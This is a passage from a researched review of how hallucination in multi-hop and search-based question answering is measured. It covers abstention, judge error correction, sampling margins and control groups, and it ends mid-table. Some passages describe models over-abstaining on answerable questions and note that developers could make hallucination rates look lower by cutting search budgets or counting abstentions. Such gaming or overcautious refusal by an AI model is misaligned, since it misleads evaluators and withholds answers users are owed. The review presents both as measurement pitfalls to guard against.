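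Sato and colleagues also tested the models on held-out questions whose documents did not support an answer. The answers-only version gave an unsupported answer to 78% of them, compared with 10% for both boundary training and word-level abstention. The 0.6-point difference between those two methods comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence that either is better. Their improvement over the answers-only version is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

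But boundary training also led the model to decline 23% of answerable questions, and the share of all answerable questions for which its answer exactly matched the key fell from 55% to 46%. Among the answers it still gave to these questions, the share that didn't match fell only from 45% to about 40%. Some of those mismatches will be correct answers in different words.

The 10% may also be too low. The answers-only model never abstained in the chain test, so it probably answered nearly all the unsupported questions too. If so, the automatic judge marked about 22% of its answers as supported by documents that were meant to support none. Either some of the documents did contain the answer, or the judge marked unsupported answers as supported.

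The results come from one model with 3 billion parameters, and larger models might switch at a different point. Larger models also store more facts, so they could answer from memory, as with MuSiQue's twins. Using invented names, as Gu and colleagues did, would largely prevent this.

### When the search misses the answer

Searches sometimes fail to find the evidence a question needs, even when no researcher has removed it. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) recorded what a model did in such cases. For each question, their system retrieved a small part of a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a "born in" link from Kafka to Prague. The model, Llama 4 Scout, had to choose its answer from the entities in that part or reply "unknown".

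The questions came from three datasets. WebQSP contains real search queries, ComplexWebQuestions adds conditions to such queries to make them require more reasoning, and PUGG is in Polish. The table gives the results on the test questions.

| Question set | Correct answer retrieved | Abstained when it was absent | Abstained when it was present | Wrong among answers when it was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
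| WebQSP | 63% | 39% | 4% | 39% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 40% | 55% | 11% | 42% |
| PUGG | 48% | 40% | 1% | 43% |

When the search had not retrieved the correct answer, 100% of the model's answers were wrong by definition, as Sawczyn and colleagues point out, because it could choose only from what had been retrieved. The abstention figures are more informative. The model declined to answer much more often when the correct answer was missing, so it had some ability to detect the gap, but it still answered between 45% and 61% of these questions.

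Dividing wrong answers by all questions gives a less obvious result. On ComplexWebQuestions, the wrong-answer share was 45% when the correct answer was absent and roughly 38% when it was present, if we treat each question as having one answer. Finding the right entity therefore did little to reduce wrong answers on that set and mainly replaced abstentions with correct answers. On the other two sets, the wrong-answer share fell more, from about 60% to about 40%.

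These comparisons are between different questions, unlike those in an evidence-removal test. A question about an obscure subject may be harder both to search for and to answer, which would exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. A retrieved graph can also contain the correct entity without supporting the answer. For example, it could include Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic but have no link from Prague to Kafka, so some of the errors in the last column may still be search failures.

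### Checking citations in HalluHard

Search has nearly solved some single-fact tests. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the questions are faulty. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites this result as a reason for building a harder test. The test has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each. This measures hallucination in multi-turn dialogue rather than on multi-hop questions, because a follow-up question doesn't have to build on the previous answer, whereas a second hop always depends on the first.

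Outside coding, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge model extracts the claims, searches for the sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, is wrongly described or doesn't support the claim. In coding, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds even one.

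The table shows the rates for two of the strongest models of late 2025.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research papers | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Coding | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

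Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but its rate on coding rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases. Both increases were small enough to be due to chance. The average combines three rates per claim with one rate per response, so it doesn't measure the share of either claims or responses that contain hallucinations.

The test measures whether the cited source supports a claim, so a true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. The 60% in the first column therefore doesn't mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 stated was false. Without search, the model has to recall which paper or guideline supports a fact, which is much harder than recalling the fact itself. Search lets it open the page, so some of the fall from 60% to 30% must come from better citations for claims that were already true.

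Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately for research papers. With search, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that their source didn't support fell from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. So GPT-5.2 with search nearly always cited a real paper, but about half the time the paper didn't support the claim. A reader who checked only that the references existed would greatly overestimate how many claims were supported.

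The researchers suggest that the models' choice of sources explains the difference. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, often available only as PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages. If that is right, some of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from citing pages it could read.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The researchers' explanation is that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, and this partial evidence is enough to make a guess worthwhile. That would also fit the rise in confident hallucination that *Anchored Confabulation* found after models received one fact.

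### Questions that no search can answer

In a search agent, the model decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again until it is ready to answer. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests such agents on 889 multi-hop questions that have no valid answer. A question may rest on a false premise, leave out necessary context or ask for something unknown, and the problem may come at the start, middle or end of the chain.

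The question "In what city was the wife of the author of *The Trial* born?" has no answer, because Kafka never married. An agent could correctly identify him, search for his wife, find Felice Bauer, to whom he was twice engaged, and answer with her birthplace, Neustadt in Upper Silesia. The search would have worked at every step, and every document could be accurate. The agent's error is treating a fiancée as a wife, which it can do only after completing the first hop.

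The benchmark separates four outcomes: a refusal that addresses the actual problem, a "pseudo-refusal", an invented answer, and a search that runs out of budget before the agent finishes. The last outcome doesn't fit into a count of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose an agent refuses 50 of 100 such questions, invents answers to 30 and runs out of budget on 20. Its hallucination rate is 30% if the denominator includes the unfinished searches and 37.5% if it doesn't. A developer might lower the first figure by cutting the budget, because more searches would end before the agent could invent an answer.

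No answer to these questions can be correct, so any agent that answers at all has a 100% error rate among its answers, as in *KG-Guard* when the right entity was missing. The wrong-answer share is the useful figure here. Researchers also need results on answerable questions, with refusals counted separately. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents to abstain, counts refusals this way on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

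### Dividing errors between retrieval and generation

A developer who wants to reduce the number of wrong answers needs to know whether to improve the search or the model that reads the results. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) sorts each response by whether the agent had sufficient evidence and by whether it answered correctly, answered wrongly or refused. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

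| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence complete | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Evidence incomplete | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The ten wrong answers in the first row are failures of generation, because the model had everything it needed. Retrieval is only partly responsible for the other 16, because the search missed a fact each time but the model answered anyway. The four correct answers in the second row are also a concern, because they are unsupported but an accuracy score would count them as successes.

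A developer can use the table to estimate the effect of each remedy. With complete evidence, the system answers 75% of questions correctly and about 17% wrongly. If a perfect search found complete evidence for the other 40 questions, and the system answered them at the same rates, it would give 75 correct answers and about 17 wrong ones in total. If the search stayed the same but the model always abstained when evidence was missing, the system would give 45 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Better abstention would therefore remove more wrong answers than better search, but better search would also add 26 correct ones.

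This estimate assumes that the questions with missing evidence are no harder than the rest. Evaluators can check this directly by adding the missing documents to the prompt and asking those questions again. Any remaining errors are generation failures, like those Gemini 1.5 Pro made on FRAMES when it had every relevant article.

In a multi-hop search, however, the model's own mistakes can cause evidence to go missing. Suppose an agent retrieves a page naming Kafka as the author of *The Trial*, misreads it, searches for Thomas Mann's birthplace, and answers Lübeck. Because it never retrieved Kafka's birthplace, this would be classified in the table as a case of incomplete evidence, even though the search tool returned what the agent asked for.

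To assign the error correctly, a grader has to find the first hop with missing evidence and check the query the agent wrote for it. If the agent searched for Kafka's birthplace and got nothing useful back, retrieval failed. If it searched for Mann's birthplace even though it already had the page naming Kafka, generation failed, and a better search engine would still have returned Lübeck, where Mann was born, instead of Kafka's birthplace.

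## How much of a measured difference is grading error or chance?

Before calculating a rate, a person or program must mark each answer right or wrong, and some of the marks will be mistaken. Suppose the answer key for the Kafka question has a single entry, "Prague". Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the key, apart from capitals and punctuation. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's words that are in the answer). A looser method, containment, accepts any answer that includes the key.

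| Answer | True? | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague | Yes | Correct | 100 | Correct |
| Praha | Yes | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |
| Prague, then in Austria-Hungary | Yes | Wrong | 40 | Correct |
| Vienna, not Prague | No | Wrong | 50 | Correct |

After the program strips the punctuation, the third answer has four words, one of which matches the key. Its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1), or 40 out of 100, which is lower than the score of the false answer below it. A judge model reads the question, the key and the answer, and a good one should grade all four answers correctly, since "Praha" is the Czech name for the city.

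Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people mark 141 answers to questions from HotpotQA and two mostly single-fact sets. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Grading by exact match would therefore give an error rate of 52% among these answers, when the true rate was 18%. Containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

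They then compared graders on answers that older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, had given to single-fact questions. Exact match did even worse on these answers, presumably because chatbots tend to answer in sentences.

| Grader | Credit lost on correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Word-overlap F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Containment | 28% | 6% |
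| Judge model with the key | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

FactForm is the researchers' own method, in which a judge also consults evidence from Wikipedia when the answer doesn't match the key. If these figures held for a model that was wrong 10% of the time, the measured error rate would be 84% with exact match, 28% with the ordinary judge and 17% with FactForm. The figures may be too pessimistic for a typical test, because the sampling took account of the answers' original marks and disputed answers may be overrepresented.

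### How often judges agree with people

Recent judges agree with people on about nine in ten factual answers. *ListQA* (2026) reports 92.8% agreement across 3,313 items in list-style answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports 92% for short answers and 94% for long ones. People also sometimes disagree with each other. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two raters gave the same mark to 95.7% of 235 responses, while the judge agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%.

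A single agreement figure doesn't show which way the judge errs. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested answers to legal questions, gives the full breakdown behind its 88.3%:

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

This judge would mark 37.9% of the answers wrong, but people marked only 28.0% wrong. One cause of the difference was answers that were true but not specific enough, like "Bohemia" for Kafka's birthplace. The judges in *ListQA* and in Feng and colleagues' tests were also slightly too strict, so judges that compare answers with an answer key may tend to overstate hallucination rates.

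A judge can also have high agreement with people and still be useless. If 5% of answers are hallucinations, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with people 95% of the time but detects no hallucinations. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about this case, which becomes more likely as models improve.

Grading error depends heavily on the choice of judge. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for his own biography, marked the false claims himself, and gave five judges a list of known falsehoods to look for. GPT-4o-mini found 34% of them, and three quarters of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% with almost no false alarms. The benchmark covered only one person's biography and didn't test whether judges could detect falsehoods that weren't on the list.

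Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can reveal correct answers that were rejected, but not wrong answers that were accepted. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test of elementary tasks, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had a second model review the answers that their judge had marked wrong. The second model considered only 3% of them possibly correct. This suggests that the judge was rarely too strict, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

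### Errors in the answer key

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that follows the reference answer it is given. Such a judge will also repeat the reference answer's mistakes, as with the outdated one that lists China as the most populous country. Feng and colleagues tested judges on 26 answers that were factually correct but wrong according to the original dataset. Judges given only the reference answer scored them 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

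The most detailed recent audit is *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which reduced OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 mostly single-fact questions to 1,000. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and the audit removed many near-duplicates of this kind. Late in the process, it dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed.

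They also replaced exact numerical answers with ranges. The old grader marked a model's answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as wrong because the answer key had 2,111,578.

These repairs changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, although the model stayed the same. (SimpleQA's headline score, F1, combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones and doesn't measure word overlap.) Dropping the 145 questions raised the score from 54.0 to 56.5, and the ranges raised it to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then removed the 73 easiest questions to keep the test difficult, which lowered the score to 55.6. This was only 0.5 points above the 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, although the individual changes were several times larger.

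Faulty answer keys tend to affect all models similarly, so rankings are fairly robust to them. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions, mostly ones that models disagreed about or all missed. It flagged 136, and a second reviewer upheld 125. Removing those 125 questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points, and the only change in ranking was that two tied models separated.

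A reported percentage reduction is less robust. If 3% of answer keys are faulty and the grader marks every answer to those questions wrong, a perfect model has a measured error rate of 3%. A model that halves its true error rate from 2% to 1% will appear to go from 4.9% to 4.0%, a cut of about a fifth. The problem grows with chain length when researchers build chains from existing single-fact questions, as in MuSiQue. If each sub-question independently had a 3% chance of a faulty answer, about 11% of four-hop chains would contain at least one faulty answer.

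### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Researchers can correct a rate if they know two things about the judge. Its detection rate is the share of hallucinations that it marks as hallucinations. Its false alarm rate is the share of all other responses that it marks as hallucinations. The rate it reports is then

observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

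true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests.

If a judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% reports a hallucination rate of 12% before a remedy and 9% after it, the true rates are 0.07/0.85, or 8.2%, and 0.04/0.85, or 4.7%. The reported rate falls by 25%, but the true rate falls by 43%. The detection rate cancels out of the true percentage cut, so for given reported rates the cut depends only on the false alarm rate. It would be 30% with a false alarm rate of 2%, and 75% with a rate of 8%.

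Lee and colleagues also show that the direction of the error depends on the true hallucination rate. When that rate is below one third, this judge overstates it, because there are many good answers to reject by mistake. Above one third, the judge understates it, because missed hallucinations outnumber wrongly rejected answers.

The judge's detection and false alarm rates are estimated from answers that people have marked, so they are uncertain too. Suppose the test had 300 questions and people had marked 100 hallucinations and 100 responses without hallucinations. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% margin of about 6 points on the corrected 8.2%, compared with about 4 if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so marking more responses without hallucinations would reduce the margin more than marking more hallucinations.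 Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to decide how many of each to mark.

The correction fails if the judge detects too few errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions in conversation, the judge detected about 20% of the faults. With a judge this weak, a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its false alarms, and a reported rate of zero is uninformative about the true rate. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge above reported 4%, the corrected rate would be −1.2%, which would mean the false alarm estimate was too high or the sample was unusual.

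### When the judge errs more in one condition

The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate before and after the remedy. A remedy that makes the model abstain more can break this assumption even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Imagine a judge that detects 90% of hallucinations, rejects 6% of correct answers and never mistakes "I don't know" for a hallucination:

| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
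|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 50 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Hallucinated | 10 | 10 |
| Judge's count of hallucinations | 13.8 | 12.0 |

Hallucinations fell 13% by the judge's grading, but the remedy prevented none and reduced the number of correct answers by 30. The measured rate fell only because the judge had fewer correct answers to wrongly mark as hallucinations.

Changes in style can have a similar effect. To find answers that confuse graders, Haas and colleagues had a judge mark each response ten times and reviewed those with the most disagreement. These included answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist, and hedged replies that could count as either an answer or an abstention. A prompt meant to reduce hallucination by asking for more caution will produce more hedged replies, which are harder to grade.

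*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which grading error reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge based on Mistral Large graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's and put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a margin of error that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated difference close to zero, but it was too uncertain to be useful.

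Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts with one model's accuracy on a human-marked sample of its answers, then adjusts that figure according to how the judge's marks on the whole test differ from its marks on the sample. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, although it estimated the lead at about 15 points.

These judges were exceptionally poor. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with about 0.82 for the judge in *Beyond Case Law*. The formula divides by this difference, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch. But even on mathematics questions, where the judges were better and the models almost equally accurate, the shared correction wrongly gave Qwen a clear lead. People therefore need to mark a sample from each condition, preferably without knowing which condition each answer came from.

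### The margin from a limited number of questions

A perfect grader would still leave sampling error, because another set of questions would give a different rate. For a rate *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 80 questions and a measured hallucination rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The error rate among answers counts only the questions the model answered, so a model that abstains a lot has a wider margin on the same test.

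The formula fails when the error rate is near zero. If a model makes no errors on 80 questions, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. For such cases, Kelly and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0% to 4.6%.

Fiedler cites Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as an important precedent for reporting this kind of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues point out that these methods assume the grader's marks are correct. If the grader makes mistakes, a large test can therefore produce a narrow margin of error around the wrong value.

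### Comparing answers to the same questions

Suppose a model gets 60 of 300 questions wrong. With a remedy, it gets 24 of those right but misses 10 that it used to answer correctly, leaving 46 wrong. The error rate falls 4.7 points, from 20% to 15.3%. If researchers treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, and they couldn't rule out chance.

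But both runs used the same questions, and 266 of them had the same result both times. Only the 34 that changed show whether the remedy helps or harms. If it had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a new mistake, so McNemar's exact test treats them as 34 coin tosses. Under that assumption, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10, in either direction, is 2.4%. The margin of error on the net gain also shrinks to about 3.8 points, so the gain is fairly unlikely to be only luck.

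The test would be invalid if researchers had chosen the 300 questions because the model got them wrong, since some of those answers would then become correct through regression to the mean alone. The test also assumes that the grader's marks are correct. The 34 pairs of answers are few enough to check by hand, but this won't find changes that the grader missed.

### Related questions and repeated tests

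Questions about the same entity are not fully independent. A model that doesn't know who wrote *The Trial* will probably miss every question that depends on that fact, whether it asks for the author's birthplace, profession or year of death. If a set has *m* questions for each entity and the correlation between their results is *r*, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With 80 questions about 20 authors, four for each, a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same author's questions widens the margin from 9 points to 12. A correlation of 1 widens it to almost 18, because the test then amounts to 20 questions. Correlated results are a particular risk in multi-hop sets that a program generates from a network of facts, since many chains can pass through the same bridge entity.

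In *Humanity's First Exam*, which groups its prompts into families of four close variants, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the twelve best models, which would widen the margins by 13% to 26%. Kelly and colleagues account for this correlation by resampling whole families. They randomly draw 136 families from the original 136, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They repeat this many times to see how much the score varies. For a multi-hop test, researchers could resample bridge entities in the same way, keeping the answers from before and after a remedy together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends grouping by question when reporting a judge's own error rates too.

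Testing more remedies makes it more likely that at least one will appear to work by chance. If 20 useless prompts each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one does is 64%. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The remedy with 24 fixes and 10 new mistakes has a p-value of 2.4%, so it passes if it was the only one tested but fails if it was one of three, because the threshold drops to 1.7%. Holm's method is less strict because it applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value and raises the threshold for each larger one.

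Haas and colleagues compared the scores of 13 models on the old and new versions of SimpleQA and marked four differences as significant at the 5% level. Chance alone should produce fewer than one on average, so it probably doesn't explain all four, but it could explain any one of them. A stricter approach is to fix the criteria before anyone grades the new answers, as Feng and colleagues did for FactForm.

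### Running the same test again

A grader can give the same answer different marks on different passes. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, the same judge marked the same 100 chat replies four times and passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. The judge ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to minimize randomness. It was marking general usability, which is more subjective than factual correctness, but the 11-point spread is larger than many improvements that papers report. Averaging several passes reduces this variation but doesn't correct a judge that is always too strict.

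The tested models' answers also vary when a prompt is repeated. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 18 models the same 544 prompts six times. Most prompts involve images, and none is a multi-hop factual question in the sense used here, so the results indicate how repetition affects a score, not how often models hallucinate. The table gives the share of prompts that models got right on one try and on all four tries. It also gives the share of families of four prompt variants in which they got every variant right on all four tries.

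| Model | One try | Four tries | Whole family, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try but by 29 points over a whole family. Refusals, which count as failures here, account for part of that gap. Without them, Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% in the last column. The scores are still far higher than they would be if every try were independent, in which case an accuracy of 91.2% would give only 23% over 16 tries. This is because the models' failures are concentrated on certain prompts. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from prompts that a model failed all six times and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

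Repeating the same questions reduces only the variation between tries. Suppose half of the variance in the 80-question test comes from differences between questions and half from chance on each try. Six runs would then cut the margin of error from 9 points to about 7, and no number of runs could bring it below 6. Asking 480 different questions once each would cut it to less than 4. Researchers who count six runs of 80 questions as 480 independent results will report a margin that is much too narrow.

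The same limit applies to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent. This is good evidence that one day's answer can mislead, but 22 questions are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. At a rate of 20%, the margin of error could be as much as 17 percentage points, however many days the test lasts. The answers may also have changed because a company updated its chatbot or because the web pages the chatbot used changed.

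Rewording a question usually changes the result more than repeating it does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave four models seven equivalent versions of questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and a mathematics set. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to two different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, this happened 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. Adding a warning against guessing to a prompt will therefore change some answers just because the wording is different, so the comparison prompt needs to be written as carefully as the warning.

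## What control group does a test of a hallucination remedy need?

Suppose researchers prompt a model to name the bridge entity, check it, and reply "I don't know" if it is unsure. The model gives 20 wrong answers to 100 multi-hop questions, compared with 30 when given only the questions. The checking may have reduced the number of wrong answers, but so could the permission to abstain, the longer prompt, or the extra text the model wrote before answering.

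Researchers use control groups to rule out such rival explanations. Here, the control group is the same model answering the same questions without the active part of the remedy, and the same grader marks both sets of answers. The active part depends on the claim being tested. For example, if the claim is that checking the bridge entity helps, both prompts should still permit the model to abstain.

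| Control | What it consists of | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The question alone | The model would have done as well without any remedy |
| Permission to abstain | The question, plus a sentence allowing "I don't know" | The model only needed permission |
| Placebo prompt | The question, plus an irrelevant instruction of equal length | Any longer prompt would have helped |
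| Equal computation | Several answers to the plain prompt, then a vote | The model only needed more computation |
| Random abstention | The plain-prompt answers, some of them withheld at random | There were fewer wrong answers only because there were fewer answers |

### Plain prompts

Many tests use only a plain prompt as the control. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, tested the model Qwen2.5 on 450 questions from HalluQA, a Chinese question set. The control prompt only asked it to answer. The other prompt also asked it to describe its thought process, state its confidence, cite relevant information and make sure the answer agreed with the facts. Hallucinations fell from 124 to 101.

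This is evidence that the longer prompt as a whole did better, but it doesn't show which of the four requests helped. The model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with whether it hallucinated (0.009), so the request for confidence probably wasn't what helped. Testing each request separately would show which ones did. The researchers sorted answers only into hallucinations and non-hallucinations, so some of the improvement could come from questions the model declined to answer.

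A remedy that retrains the model needs a control that retrains it too. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes training small models to abstain on questions where an internal signal suggested doubt. A control model got extra training on the same questions but wasn't taught to abstain. It hallucinated as much as the original model and still answered nearly everything, so extra practice on those questions doesn't explain the benefit. The comparison used only 250 questions, and the answers were graded by matching text.

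### Permission to abstain

Letting a model abstain can greatly reduce its wrong answers, even with no other change. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions, then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The published figures imply that the share of wrong answers fell from about 21% to about 6%. A developer could present that as a 70% cut in hallucinations, although the only change was the extra option and the models lost more correct answers than wrong ones.

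Ling and colleagues argue that much of this abstention doesn't reflect real uncertainty. When they removed the option to abstain and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. Random guessing would get 50%, so we would expect a score of 66% if a model knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. The models abstained too often, but the questions they declined were harder than average, since they had scored about 79% on the full set.

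The effect also depends on the format and the model. In the same study, adding "Unknown" to four-option questions changed little, with abstention between 0.2% and 7.4%. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test on Arctic science, eight current models abstained on 0% to 63% of the questions even though the correct answer was among the options. The lowest and highest figures both came from OpenAI models. Researchers therefore have to run this control for each model they test and can't reuse results from an earlier study or a related model.

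Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, did include this control, and it did nearly as well as the remedy. The test had 50 items, ten of which the model could answer from the supplied text. For the other 40, the right response was to abstain, because the text lacked the answer or gave two conflicting ones, for example. The remedy combined an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient with a gate, a program that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate calculates

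*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

where *A* is the agreement among three attempts, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that come from the supplied text. It blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained, as a share of all 50 items.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
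|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction only | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate only | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Instruction and gate | 0% | 0% | 4% |

For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the instruction alone eliminated hallucinations, so the gate couldn't improve on it. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate cut the number of hallucinated items from three to two. A difference of one item is far too small to show a benefit, especially as the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary. Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms, but the table doesn't support this for the two stronger models. Hintsanen does state that the gate adds no value if a larger test finds no improvement over the instruction alone.

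The full method takes about 22 model calls per question. Like the instruction, it led GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to each decline one of the ten answerable items.

The correct response to 40 of the 50 items was to abstain, so a program that always abstained would have scored 80%. The gate alone scored about the same, with 80%, 82% and 76% on the three models. Unlike that program, the gate preserved every correct answer on the ten answerable items.

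The best evidence for the gate comes from another test, with 100 TruthfulQA questions and no supporting text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained as instructed only 62 times, but the gate blocked all 100 answers. A system that never answers would also have scored 100% on this test, which counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. Without supporting text, the gate's design also makes it block almost every answer, because *C* is zero and *A* and *P* must add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2 for an answer to pass. The result shows that a program can enforce abstention when a weak model doesn't follow instructions, but not that it can tell good answers from bad ones.

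### Placebo prompts

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment that resembles the real one but lacks its active ingredient. The equivalent here is a prompt of the same length and style with irrelevant content. These two instructions both have 17 words:

- **Remedy:** "Before you answer, name the entity that links the two facts and check that it is right."
- **Placebo:** "Before you answer, read the question to the end and write your reply in clear, plain English."

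If the placebo reduces wrong answers as much as the remedy does, naming the bridge entity isn't what helped. But the placebo's wording could itself make answers worse. If it asked for a one-sentence reply, for example, it might stop the model from working through the hops, and the remedy would look better only because the placebo had done harm.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide a useful example in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, which studied whether models see connections that the evidence doesn't support. In one task, a model read descriptions of two groups of animals. Both groups had the same proportion of good behavior, but one had twice as many descriptions. Most models strongly preferred a teammate from the group with more descriptions. A reminder to compare proportions reduced this preference in the three models tested with it.

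To check whether any added text would have the same effect as their reminder, Mai and colleagues wrote a placebo reminder of about the same length. It told the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. The placebo produced smaller or less consistent changes in the models' internal activity than the real reminder. But they report this comparison only for internal activity, not for the models' choices, and a test of a hallucination remedy has to compare the models' answers.

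A second experiment in the same paper did compare choices, and its results show that the choice of placebo matters a lot. The researchers directly adjusted a small Llama model's internal activity, using the ten features that the reminder had changed most. They then tried three sham adjustments. A model with no preference between the groups would choose the smaller one 50% of the time.

| Adjustment | Chose the smaller group |
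|---|---|
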